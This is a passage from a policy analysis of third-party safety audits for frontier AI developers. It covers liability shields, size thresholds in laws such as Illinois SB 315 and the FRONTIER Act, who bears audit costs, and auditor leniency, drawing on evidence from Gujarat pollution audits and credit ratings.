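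The companies in METR's report all have large teams of their own, although an audit's information is often worth most to a developer with no internal tests. The absence of novices from the report doesn't show that they want audits less, because METR concentrates on the most capable models and few small developers have been offered a free assessment. As a result, donors' money currently goes mainly to audits of expert developers, who may learn the least from them, though their models probably pose the greatest risks.

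### Laws that reward certification

A government can encourage audits by giving certified developers an advantage in court. Several American states have considered doing this through independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses to certify AI systems against set safety outcomes.

California's SB 813 would originally have given developers immunity from civil lawsuits over harm caused by a certified model, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). Within weeks, legislators replaced immunity with a weaker protection. Courts would presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, but the person suing could try to prove otherwise, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The bill stalled in committee in May 2025.

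Legislators revived SB 813 in January 2026, and LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) records that the governor signed it on September 9. The bill had changed greatly by then. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), which describes the June 2026 version, lists no protection from lawsuits. Under that version, a state commission would write two standards, one for compliance with the law and a higher one for systems that substantially exceed it. IVOs would be auditors with proven expertise in assessing models against the higher standard.

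A developer that met the higher standard would mainly gain a way to stand out. Two clear grades might help customers who cannot read a technical report, the problem Zhang and colleagues describe. But this benefit depends on customers caring about the result, and it may take years. A companion law, AB 1405, gives the state until January 2029 to set up a register of AI auditors. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills because it thought they would add to a patchwork of conflicting standards.

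Connecticut offers a modest legal advantage. Under *Public Act No. 26-100* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026), the state's consumer protection department will run a trial with up to five IVOs. Each applicant must define an acceptable level of risk for every harm it covers and propose ways to measure whether models meet it. The trial starts in October 2027, according to the legislature's research office (OLR, 2026), and ends in March 2031.

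If someone sues a certified developer over an injury or property damage caused by its model, the developer can present its certificate as evidence, provided the certificate covers that harm. It cannot use the certificate against the state's attorney general or agencies, or against anyone if it acted recklessly, misled the IVO about something important or failed to make a required correction.

Nobody knows how much weight a jury would give such a certificate. The state must evaluate the trial program by the end of 2028, 15 months after it starts, and few lawsuits involving certified models are likely to have finished by then. The evaluation may therefore show how many developers took part but not whether certification helped them in court.

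### Whether a legal shield attracts the right developers

To see which developers would respond to full immunity, suppose in the worked example that a developer's only loss from an unsafe release is legal damages, and that passing an audit removes them. The auditor still misses 10% of unsafe models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. The table gives the audit's value to each developer in millions of dollars.

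| Developer | Without immunity | With immunity |
|---|---|---|
| Novice, 20% chance that its model is unsafe | 4.60 | 5.20 |
| Expert with its own test, same prior | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| Overconfident novice that believes the chance is 2% | 0 | 0.06 |
| Novice with a 20% prior and only $4 million to lose | 0 | 0.08 |
| Novice, 90% chance that its model is unsafe | 0 | 0.90 |

If an audit costs $500,000, the ordinary novice would buy one even without immunity. Immunity leads only the novice whose model is probably unsafe and the expert to buy an audit they would otherwise skip, and in both cases society is worse off.

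The expert uses the audit to release models that its own test had flagged, which costs society $1.08 million on average when an unsafe release does $100 million of harm. The other new buyer costs society more, an average of $8.1 million. Without immunity, it would withhold its model even after a pass, because the model would still have a 50% chance of being unsafe, but with immunity it has nothing to lose and releases any model that passes.

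Zhang and colleagues are more hopeful about legal protection for certified developers. They argue that combining liability with reduced exposure for certified companies would probably work better than either policy alone when customers understand little and companies have poor incentives. But in their model only a reliable product can get a certificate, and immunity is much more dangerous if auditors make mistakes, and more so if they are lenient. Weil adds that a liable company has a reason to reduce risk in any way that is worth the cost, while a protected one only has a reason to do what earns the certificate.

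Connecticut's exceptions address part of this problem. A developer would probably count as reckless, and lose the use of its certificate, if it released a model it thought had an even chance of being unsafe. An expert that hid a bad internal result from the IVO could lose it too. But a smaller reward attracts fewer developers. If a certificate reduced expected damages by a quarter, the audit would be worth $330,000 to the expert and nothing to the novice with the 90% prior, so neither would pay $500,000 for it.

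No version of the liability shield gives an overconfident novice, or one with little to lose, enough reason to buy an audit. Auditing either could prevent a great deal of harm if the developer then acted on the result, but even full immunity is worth less than $100,000 to each, because a developer will not pay much for protection from damages that it doesn't expect to owe or couldn't afford to pay.

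## What the law requires of large and small developers, and who bears the cost

A government can require audits of developers that might otherwise skip them because they are overconfident or have little to lose. But lawmakers have so far aimed nearly all their rules on frontier audits at the largest companies, which usually know the most about their own models. Under every rule in the table, the company that needs the audit or its supplier chooses the auditor and normally pays.

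| Rule | Who needs an audit | Who chooses and pays | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers with a model trained on more than 10²⁶ operations and annual revenue above $500 million | The developer | January 2028, then yearly |
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill), compliance audit | Developers with such a model that in three years earned over $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development | The developer | One year after the bill becomes law, then yearly |
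| FRONTIER Act, assessment by an IVO | The same, but with over $5 billion earned and at least $10 billion spent | The developer, from a list of licensed IVOs | One year after the first IVO with spare capacity gets a licence, then at least every six months |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Six companies that signed | The company | Hire an auditor by December 31, 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Companies that signed and whose models pose systemic risks | The company | August 2025 |
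| EU Digital Services Act | Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | The platform | August 2023, then yearly |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Employers of any size that use automated hiring tools | The employer or the tool's vendor | July 2023, then yearly |

### Illinois and the FRONTIER Act

The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 in July 2026. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026), legislators took many of its main duties from laws in California and New York, but the duty to get an audit is new.

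Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lets the developer pay its auditor as long as the fee does not depend on the findings. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor can read unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on site without taking notes. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

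The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act, which mainly requires publishing and following a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The plan must explain how the developer decides whether a model is dangerous, but each developer sets its own thresholds. A developer could therefore pass the audit by following a weak plan.

A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. If an audit costs $500,000, a company that expects the full penalty would save money by complying. But a deep audit could cost the developer more than $1 million, including its own staff time and the risk of a leak.

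The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would put heavier duties on the biggest companies. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the bill in July 2026, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending in committee. The bill's annual compliance audit closely resembles Illinois's. A top-tier developer would also need a licensed IVO to judge whether its plan, its monitoring and its handling of detected risks were adequate. The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the bill, makes the same distinction between whether a company follows its plan and whether the plan would work if followed.

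The IVO would have more power than the compliance auditor. It would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not ask for changes first. The developer would have 14 days to explain what it would fix, and the IVO another seven to say whether that was enough. Officials could order an extra assessment after a serious incident. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, or $365 million for a developer that refused an assessment for a year.

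The bill would also protect IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they had assessed. In Simunic's model of audit fees, this removes much of the auditor's expected loss and should make assessments cheaper, but it also removes one of the auditor's reasons to be careful. The bill relies instead on the threat of losing a licence, which an IVO would face if models it verified turned out to carry unacceptable risks that it had not reported.

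Illinois will accept compliance with a federal law in place of its own requirements if the state's emergency management agency judges the two substantially equivalent. A developer covered by both laws might then need only one compliance audit. Without such a provision, a developer could pay the same fixed cost again in each state that passed a law.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from six companies signed a two-page accord on AI safety. As described by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it calls for four layers of control:

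- The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

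In December, the signatories (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) each agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place by the end of January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). There is no deadline for finishing the audits.

A company could meet this commitment very cheaply. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment or what independence requires, so two companies could both comply with very different levels of rigour. Desai's firm sells AI audits and would gain from stricter rules, but the criticism is correct. Anthropic and OpenAI could probably count the evaluators who already work in their offices towards the commitment.

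The accord covers companies that chose to sign it, whatever their size. None of the six signatories is a small developer. Amazon and Microsoft have not signed either, though both have published policies on dangerous capabilities.

### The European code for AI models

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. It presumes that a model poses such risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Act requires these developers to evaluate their models but does not require them to use outside evaluators. The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, adds that requirement. Companies can show that they comply with the Act by signing the code or by other means. Meta declined to sign when the code came out.

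A company that signs must appoint qualified external evaluators for each systemic risk, with two exceptions. It can skip them if its model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process. It can also skip them if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found no qualified evaluators. In that case it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

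While the code was still in draft, *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* (Soder and Oueslati, 2025) proposed an exemption only for companies that had searched for an evaluator for four weeks without success. Such an exemption is sensible when auditors are scarce, but companies could abuse it. A developer that offered a low fee and demanded strict confidentiality might receive no applications, and could then proceed without an evaluator.

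Established developers can use the exception for similar models more easily than new ones. To rely on it, a company needs detailed knowledge of the older model. An established developer normally has this for its own earlier models, but a new developer has no earlier models and may know little about other companies' models. So an expert developer can sometimes avoid an external evaluation that a novice with an equally capable model would need.

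Under the code, small companies can comply in simpler ways and may be excused from some reporting. They can also ask the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, for support or resources, but the code does not guarantee funding for their evaluators.

### What happened under two older laws

The Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor cannot charge a fee that depends on the result, cannot have sold related services to the platform in the previous 12 months, and cannot audit the same platform for more than ten consecutive years. The first platforms to come under the law published their reports in late 2024.

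The law's threshold is based on number of users, not revenue. Wikipedia therefore needs an audit, even though the nonprofit Wikimedia Foundation runs it largely on donations. To pay for the audit, the Foundation has to use donors' money or give up other projects.

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated tool to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates the rate at which the tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group, then divides each rate by the rate for the group selected most often. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The employer must publish the results, but the law sets no minimum ratio.

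For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found only 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that applicants should receive. The researchers could not tell how many of the other employers had broken the law, because it applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does so. An employer with a poor ratio has a reason to decide that the law doesn't cover its tool, because a rejected applicant could use the published figure in court.

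The New York State Comptroller's office reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city agency in charge had received only two complaints in about two years. The agency had checked 32 companies and found one possible violation, while the Comptroller's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17. When the auditors tested the city's helpline, staff misdirected most of their calls.

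An employer risked little by ignoring the law. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. A full year of violations could cost about $546,500. If an audit cost a hypothetical $50,000, an employer could expect to save money by skipping it as long as the chance of paying that full fine was below about 9%. Two complaints in two years suggest that the real chance was much lower.

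The Digital Services Act avoids this problem because the Commission publishes a list of the platforms it covers, so anyone can tell when a report is missing. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act would do something similar by requiring large developers to register and having the government publish their names. A developer that wrongly decided it was exempt would not appear on the list, but few companies train frontier models, so journalists and competitors would probably notice.

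### Who ends up paying

Cost incidence means who ends up poorer because of a charge, which may not be whoever receives the invoice. It depends heavily on whether the cost rises with each sale.

Suppose a large developer can sell 10 × (1 − p/100) million subscriptions at a price of p dollars a year, and each subscriber costs $20 to serve. Its most profitable price is $60, which attracts 4 million subscribers. A new rule adds $2 to the cost of each subscriber, perhaps by requiring outside reviewers to check a sample of every customer's use. The most profitable price rises to $61, so customers pay half of the extra cost. The developer absorbs the other half and loses 100,000 subscribers.

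The share passed on to customers varies with the market. Under perfect competition it is

ε_S / (ε_S + ε_D)

where ε_S measures how strongly supply responds to price and ε_D measures how strongly demand does. If sellers can expand at constant cost, ε_S is infinite and customers pay everything. A single seller with constant costs and straight-line demand, like the developer above, passes on half.

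An annual audit fee of $500,000, by contrast, does not change the $20 cost of serving one more subscriber, so the most profitable price is still $60. The developer keeps charging that price, and its owners bear the whole fee.

The next table adds a small developer with a hundredth as many customers. Its yearly development costs are proportionally higher than the large developer's.

| | Large developer | Small developer |
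|---|---|---|
| Subscribers at $60 | 4 million | 40,000 |
| Revenue | $240 million | $2.4 million |
| Cost of serving subscribers | $80 million | $800,000 |
| Development costs | $100 million | $1.2 million |
| Profit with no extra cost | $60 million | $400,000 |
| Profit with a $500,000 audit | $59.5 million | Loss of $100,000 |
| Profit with an extra cost of $2 per subscriber | $52.1 million | $321,000 |

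The large developer would much rather pay for the audit than pay a cost per subscriber, and the small developer would prefer the opposite. The small developer can't save itself by raising its price, since $60 was already the most profitable price, so it closes or never opens. Its subscribers then also bear part of the cost. Someone who would have paid up to $80 loses $20 of benefit, and the 40,000 subscribers together lose $800,000 a year.

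Each developer in this example has its own customers. When developers compete for the same customers, a fixed fee can eventually raise prices. Suppose seven identical developers share a market in which the price is 100 − 10Q dollars, where Q is the total number of subscribers in millions. Each chooses how many people to serve, spends $20 to serve each subscriber, and has fixed costs of $9 million a year. The price settles at $30, and each developer makes a profit of $1 million.

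If a $1.5 million audit is compulsory, each of the seven developers loses $500,000, so one leaves. With six developers, the price rises to about $31.43. Subscribers pay nearly $10 million a year more in total, which is more than the $9 million cost of the six audits. The remaining developers' profits rise from $1 million to about $2.6 million each, even after paying for the audits.

A flat audit requirement can therefore benefit the companies that stay in the market. This is a reason for some caution when large developers ask for compulsory audits, though it doesn't show that this benefit is their motive. The effect depends on the fee being large compared with a developer's profits, and a $500,000 fee will not decide whether a company that spends billions on training enters the market.

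Exempting a developer can shift the cost to the companies that build on its models. Soder and Oueslati point out that European start-ups build products on models from much larger companies, which can refuse to answer their questions about safety. If nobody has audited the model, each start-up has to test it or accept the risk. If 1,000 start-ups each spend $5,000 on tests that produce roughly the same results, they spend $5 million in total, ten times the price of one $500,000 audit. Local Law 144 allows employers to avoid some of this duplication, since a tool's vendor can commission one audit for several of them to use.

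### Where to set the size threshold

Supporters of high thresholds want to protect small companies from costs they cannot afford. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte that the bill covers only "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models" and leaves start-ups free to build new technology.

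The argument is good for companies with a few million dollars in revenue, but few of them could train a frontier model. A chip that performs 400 trillion operations a second needs about 69 million hours to perform 10²⁶ operations, which would cost roughly $139 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. A $500,000 audit would add less than 0.4% to that bill, or about 1.4% if the computing cost a quarter as much.

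The fee is also small for companies that only just meet the thresholds. In Illinois, it would be 0.1% of such a company's revenue. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company with average revenue of about $17 million a year could qualify, and the fee would be 3% of that revenue, but the company would also be spending at least $333 million a year on AI development. If legislators cut the Illinois threshold to $50 million, a tenth of its present level, the fee would still be no more than 1% of a qualifying company's revenue.

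Revenue is a poor indicator of risk. The table applies both laws to four hypothetical developers, each with a model trained on more than 10²⁶ operations and steady revenue for three years.

| Annual revenue | AI spending over three years | Illinois | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10 billion | Exempt | Exempt |
| $20 million | $1.2 billion | Exempt | Compliance audit |
| $600 million | $700 million | Compliance audit | Exempt |
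| $2 billion | $12 billion | Compliance audit | Compliance audit and IVO |

A developer that spends heavily but has little revenue is the most troubling case. It might use a very capable model only for its own research, and neither law would require an audit because it has nothing to sell. Yet the FRONTIER Act explicitly includes the risks of internal use in its assessments of very large developers. The bill's sponsors could close this gap by covering developers with either high revenue or high spending, instead of only those with both.

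Thresholds based on computing can also become outdated. If better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to build today will take an eighth as many in three years. A developer could then build it without counting as a frontier developer. The FRONTIER Act directs an official to consider such improvements when reviewing the thresholds but allows that official only to raise them, so Congress would have to pass another law to lower them.

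A high threshold also exempts the developers most likely to learn from an audit. In the worked example, an audit is worth about 25 times as much to a novice with a 20% chance of an unsafe model as to an expert with its own test. Soder and Oueslati write that major companies can hire cybersecurity experts and social scientists themselves, while smaller ones depend much more on outsiders.

The FRONTIER Act also mismatches developers and types of audit. A novice's main problem is probably that its plan overlooks something important. An IVO could point out the omission, but the bill requires one only for very large developers. The smaller developers it covers need only a compliance audit, which checks whether they follow the plan they wrote. An earlier House bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have required an IVO for every developer with more than $500 million in annual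 revenue, according to Cybersecurity Dive. But that bill's IVOs would have checked compliance with transparency rules, so they might not have helped much with a bad plan either.

### Exempting small developers or helping them pay

The best argument for exempting small developers is that some audits cost more than they are worth to anybody. If the novice's gains, losses and potential harm to outsiders in the worked example all shrank by the same proportion, the audit would still cost $500,000, which could be more than it was worth.

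- If an unsafe release would do less than about $3 million of harm, the audit costs more than everyone together would gain from it. An exemption is the right choice.
- If the harm would be between about $3 million and $11 million, society gains from the audit but the developer would not buy it. This is where a requirement or a subsidy can help.
- If the harm would be greater still, a novice with accurate beliefs would pay for the audit itself. A requirement would matter mainly for developers that underestimate their risk.

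If a developer in the middle range could do $5 million of harm, the audit is worth $230,000 to the developer and $860,000 to society. A subsidy of $270,000 would be just enough to persuade the developer to buy it. A requirement would produce the same audit but leave the developer $270,000 worse off, and the developer might leave the market.

A small company can sometimes do great harm. Suppose the developer with a twentieth of the original stakes has a model that could still do $100 million of harm. Even after passing an audit, the model would have a 2.7% chance of being unsafe. The expected harm would be $2.7 million, far more than the $500,000 gain from a safe release. A regulator should want stronger evidence for such a model than one passed audit, whoever pays for it.

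A shortage of auditors is another reason to exempt small developers. If only a few teams can audit frontier models to a high standard, auditing minor models leaves them less time for major ones. The EU code already allows for a shortage by excusing companies that cannot find an evaluator, and the FRONTIER Act's duty to hire an IVO starts only after the government has licensed one with spare capacity. California and Virginia have taken early steps towards registering or licensing auditors, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. This could help companies find qualified auditors.

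Soder and Oueslati expect compulsory audits to ease the shortage of auditors over time. If large companies have to buy audits, more people will train as auditors, prices will fall, and small developers will benefit most. This seems likely in the long run, but at first large companies could outbid everyone else for the few auditors available. Soder and Oueslati also recommend grants and competitions to build up the market, and these could start before any requirement took effect.

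Article 62 of the EU's AI Act requires the bodies that certify high-risk AI systems, such as some facial recognition systems, to consider small providers' needs and charge them less in proportion to their size. This rule does not cover external evaluations of general-purpose models under the code.

If small developers pay less than their audits cost, someone else has to cover the difference. Suppose an auditor has one large client and four small ones, and each audit costs $500,000 to perform. If the small clients pay $100,000 each, the large one has to pay $2.1 million for the auditor to break even. But the large client can switch to an auditor with no small clients and pay $500,000. The first auditor then loses the money that covered the discounts, and has to turn small clients away or find other funding. A discount rule therefore works better if a public fund or an industry-wide charge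 covers the gap.

Subsidizing only the audit fee would still leave a small company with the work of preparing. Desai warns that an expensive process would shut smaller firms out, and argues that expectations should match the risks. One way to do this is to give small developers a free screening test and require a full audit only of models that fail it. In the earlier example of a novice with a 20% chance of an unsafe model, screening roughly halved the number of full audits. It would avoid far more of them among small developers whose models are nearly all harmless, provided the test rarely flagged safe models.

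## When the developer chooses and pays the auditor

There are good arguments for letting developers hire their own auditors. Developers create the risk and earn the revenue, so it seems fair for them to pay. Funding can also grow with demand, because a developer that releases twice as many models can order twice as many audits without waiting for a legislature to approve a bigger budget.

Auditors also need the developer's cooperation, and a developer will probably cooperate more readily with an auditor it picked and trusts with its secrets. Even METR, which takes no fees from developers, designed the terms of its Frontier Risk Report to keep good relations with the companies.

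Having the developer choose and pay the auditor works well when the developer wants to learn something. A company that hires biologists to find out whether its model is dangerous gains nothing from a flattering answer. But when a company buys a report to show to a regulator or customer, a favourable report may be worth more to it than an accurate one.

### How repeat business and shopping reward leniency

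Suppose an auditor has ten developers as clients, makes a profit of $200,000 a year from each, and expects each to stay for five more years. The auditor then finds that one client's model is unsafe. If it reports this, the client leaves and the auditor loses $1 million in future profit. If it passes the model, it keeps the client unless somebody discovers the false report, in which case it loses its licence and all $10 million of its expected future profit. Passing the unsafe model is therefore more profitable on average if the chance of discovery is below 10%.

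An auditor with n equally valuable clients profits from being lenient if the chance of discovery is below 1/n. This threshold is 50% for an auditor with two clients, and an auditor with only one has nothing to lose by being lenient. Few companies train frontier models, so auditors who specialise in these models cannot spread their income over many clients. Anthropic addresses this problem with a rule that its evaluators must not depend on it financially.

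An auditor can be lenient without lying, by softening the wording of a report, accepting a narrow scope, or interpreting an ambiguous result in the developer's favor.

Shopping among auditors can mislead the public even if every auditor is honest. The auditor in the worked example passes 10% of unsafe models by mistake. A developer that can try several such auditors and publish only a pass has several chances to get an unsafe model approved. The table assumes that 20% of models are unsafe, each auditor wrongly flags 10% of safe models, and auditors' errors are independent.

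| Auditors the developer can try | Unsafe models that get a pass | Share of passed models that are unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 27% | 6.4% |
| 5 | 41% | 9.3% |
| 10 | 65% | 14% |

If auditors all use similar tests, they make the same mistakes, and the developer gains less from trying another auditor. But shopping for an auditor also affects which auditors stay in business. Strict auditors lose clients to lenient ones, so the average auditor becomes more lenient even if no individual auditor changes its standards.

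### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, India, made audits compulsory for plants likely to pollute heavily. Each plant hired and paid a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured its pollution and reported to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator over two years.

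The plants in Gujarat paid for what they wanted, which was cheap paperwork. They spent an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) on an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000. At the price the plants paid, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered all 473 plants that needed a private audit in the regions around the state's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a reformed system with four parts:

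- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool, which the researchers had raised for the study, paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. This was enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days after the audit.
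- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also re-checked some plants in the ordinary system, without telling the auditors that this might happen. The researchers could then compare reported pollution with actual pollution in both groups.

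| | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Readings for airborne particles just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Readings for airborne particles just below the limit, according to re-checks | 19% | 14% |

Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but 59% of readings in the re-checks were above it. Auditors seem to have invented figures that were low enough to pass and high enough to look believable. The reforms cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, although auditors still reported suspiciously many readings just below the limit (between 75% and 100% of it).

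Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the research network the researchers belong to. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. The regulator usually tolerated small violations, but if a plant's pollution exceeded ten times the limit, it often cut off the plant's electricity or ordered the plant to close. The dirtiest plants therefore had the most to fear from an honest report. Honest audits of AI developers might have less effect, because many AI audits carry no penalty for a bad result.

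Losing the choice of auditor did not make plants less willing to take part. In the first year, 70% of plants in the reformed system submitted a report, compared with 74% in the ordinary one. In the second year, the figures were 70% and 64%. Neither difference was statistically significant. But around 30% of plants submitted nothing under either system, so better incentives for auditors did not stop some plants from avoiding audits altogether.

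Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reforms cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300, but they say these figures are far from definitive.

### What the experiment does not separate

The reforms stopped plants from choosing their auditors and, at the same time, changed who paid the auditors, raised their fees and created a real chance that their work would be re-checked. The sample was too small to test each change separately, so nobody can say how much of the 80% drop in false reports came from changing who paid.

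In the study's second year, 15 audit firms worked in both systems at once. Firms working in both systems reported more honestly at the reformed plants, so the improvement came from the rules rather than from better auditors. This result also suggests that auditors can overcome at least some of the loyalty to clients that some psychologists have argued makes true impartiality impossible.

Auditors' pollution readings also rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when bonuses for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonuses had a separate effect. This evidence is weaker than the main results because every auditor in the reformed system became eligible for the bonuses at the same time.

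Higher pay alone probably would not have worked. Taking proper measurements cost auditors an estimated 26,000 rupees more per plant than inventing them, but the fee was only 21,000 rupees higher than in the ordinary system. On average, an honest auditor therefore earned less than one who had invented readings in the ordinary system. Without re-checks, auditors could have taken the higher fee and kept inventing readings.

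Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform support each other. If a central pool pays but the plant still chooses, the plant can shop for a lenient auditor. If a regulator assigns the auditor but nobody checks the readings, the plant can offer a bribe. An assigned auditor whose fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring will be tempted to skip the measurements.

### When bond issuers began paying for ratings

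Credit ratings are a clearer example of a change in who pays. A rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Rating agencies once charged the investors who used their ratings. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds instead, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in 1974.

*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's began charging issuers four years before S&P did, which created a natural experiment. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A general improvement in the bond market cannot explain the rise, because Moody's was rating the same bonds.

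The average increase was small, about a fifth of a rating category, but Jiang and colleagues calculate that it saved a typical issuer $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds where the conflict of interest was greater, because their issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating.

S&P's earlier ratings could have been too harsh, so the rise does not prove that its later ones were less accurate. But excessive harshness would not easily explain why only the bonds with greater conflicts of interest benefited. The change gave issuers more bargaining power as well as making them pay, so this study also doesn't fully separate the effect of paying from the effect of choosing the rater.

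The distortion was much smaller than in Gujarat, perhaps because rating agencies had more to lose. Investors could see which bonds defaulted and stop trusting an agency that had rated them highly. In Gujarat, the regulator barely reviewed the audits because it thought they were so unreliable, and an honest auditor therefore gained little from a good reputation.

Competition could weaken the protection that reputation gives. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) studied the growth of Fitch, a third rating agency. In the typical industry, Fitch issued fewer than a tenth of bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Where its share grew more, S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings, and those ratings were less closely related to the interest rates investors demanded.

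The ratings also became worse at predicting defaults. In one analysis, when Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated as risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safe. When Fitch's share was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely. One possible reason is that competition reduced the future profits an agency could protect by being accurate. Ratings shopping is a less convincing explanation, because S&P and Moody's rated nearly every bond that Fitch did.

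Other researchers dispute this result. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings once they accounted for unobserved differences between industries. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers ratings of governments from 2000 to 2016, found that S&P's and Moody's ratings were higher after Fitch gained market share but lower after a smaller agency, DBRS, did. The paper also suggests that pressure from regulators made agencies less likely to inflate ratings to win business.

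The Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, argues that charging issuers for ratings gives investors a stronger and less biased signal than charging investors or having the government sponsor ratings. It points out that even among the mortgage investments at the centre of the 2008 financial crisis, those with higher ratings defaulted less often over ten years. This is a low standard, however. If an agency raised every rating by two grades, safer investments would still have higher ratings, but people who relied on a particular grade would take more risk than they intended.

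Reputation will probably protect the public less in AI than in the bond market. Thousands of companies issue bonds and some default every year, so investors can build a record of each rating agency's accuracy. Catastrophes caused by AI models would be rare, so an auditor could be lenient for years before one exposed it. More auditors would still bring fees down, but a government that encourages competition while developers choose their auditors may also encourage leniency.

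### Two models of auditing in AI

Careful auditors are harder to hire if nobody can tell them apart from careless ones. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) studies how a government could reward good auditing in that situation, using a model with 50 auditors and 50 AI companies. Each auditor chooses whether to invest in high-quality methods, which can detect unsafe behaviour but cost more than they bring in. Each company sees how good its auditor is and then decides whether to develop its AI safely. Auditors and companies gradually copy the strategies that earn others the most.

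Giving every auditor the same payment changes nothing, because superficial audits remain more profitable. Paying auditors for each unsafe company they catch can encourage thorough audits, but the incentive disappears once companies respond by behaving safely. Suppose, for illustration, that a thorough audit costs $1 million more than a superficial one and catches 60% of unsafe companies, and that the government pays $3 million per catch. Against an unsafe company, a thorough auditor expects to gain $1.8 million for the extra $1 million. But once companies see that audits are thorough and behave safely, the auditor catches nobody, spends the extra $1 million per audit for no reward, and goes back to superficial work. The companies can then become unsafe again.

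Bova et al. call these rewards "Adversarial Incentives". They recommend "Vigilant Incentives", under which the government pays every auditor except those it finds to have missed unsafe behaviour they should have detected. In the example, a thorough auditor with a safe client would keep $2 million after its extra costs. A superficial auditor with an unsafe client would get $3 million unless the government discovered the behaviour the auditor had missed. Thorough work would pay better on average if the chance of discovery were above one third.

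A larger reward partly makes up for weak government monitoring. With a reward of $10 million per audit, a 10% chance of discovery would be enough, but the reward would cost 20 times as much as a $500,000 audit. If the government never discovered anything, no reward would work. Bova et al. accept that their proposal needs a government that can monitor the AI market well.

The results also depend on companies knowing how good their auditor is and on auditors not taking bribes. The benefits were weaker with only about ten AI companies, which is closer to the real number of frontier developers. Rewarding auditors can also slow companies down unnecessarily when the risks are low.

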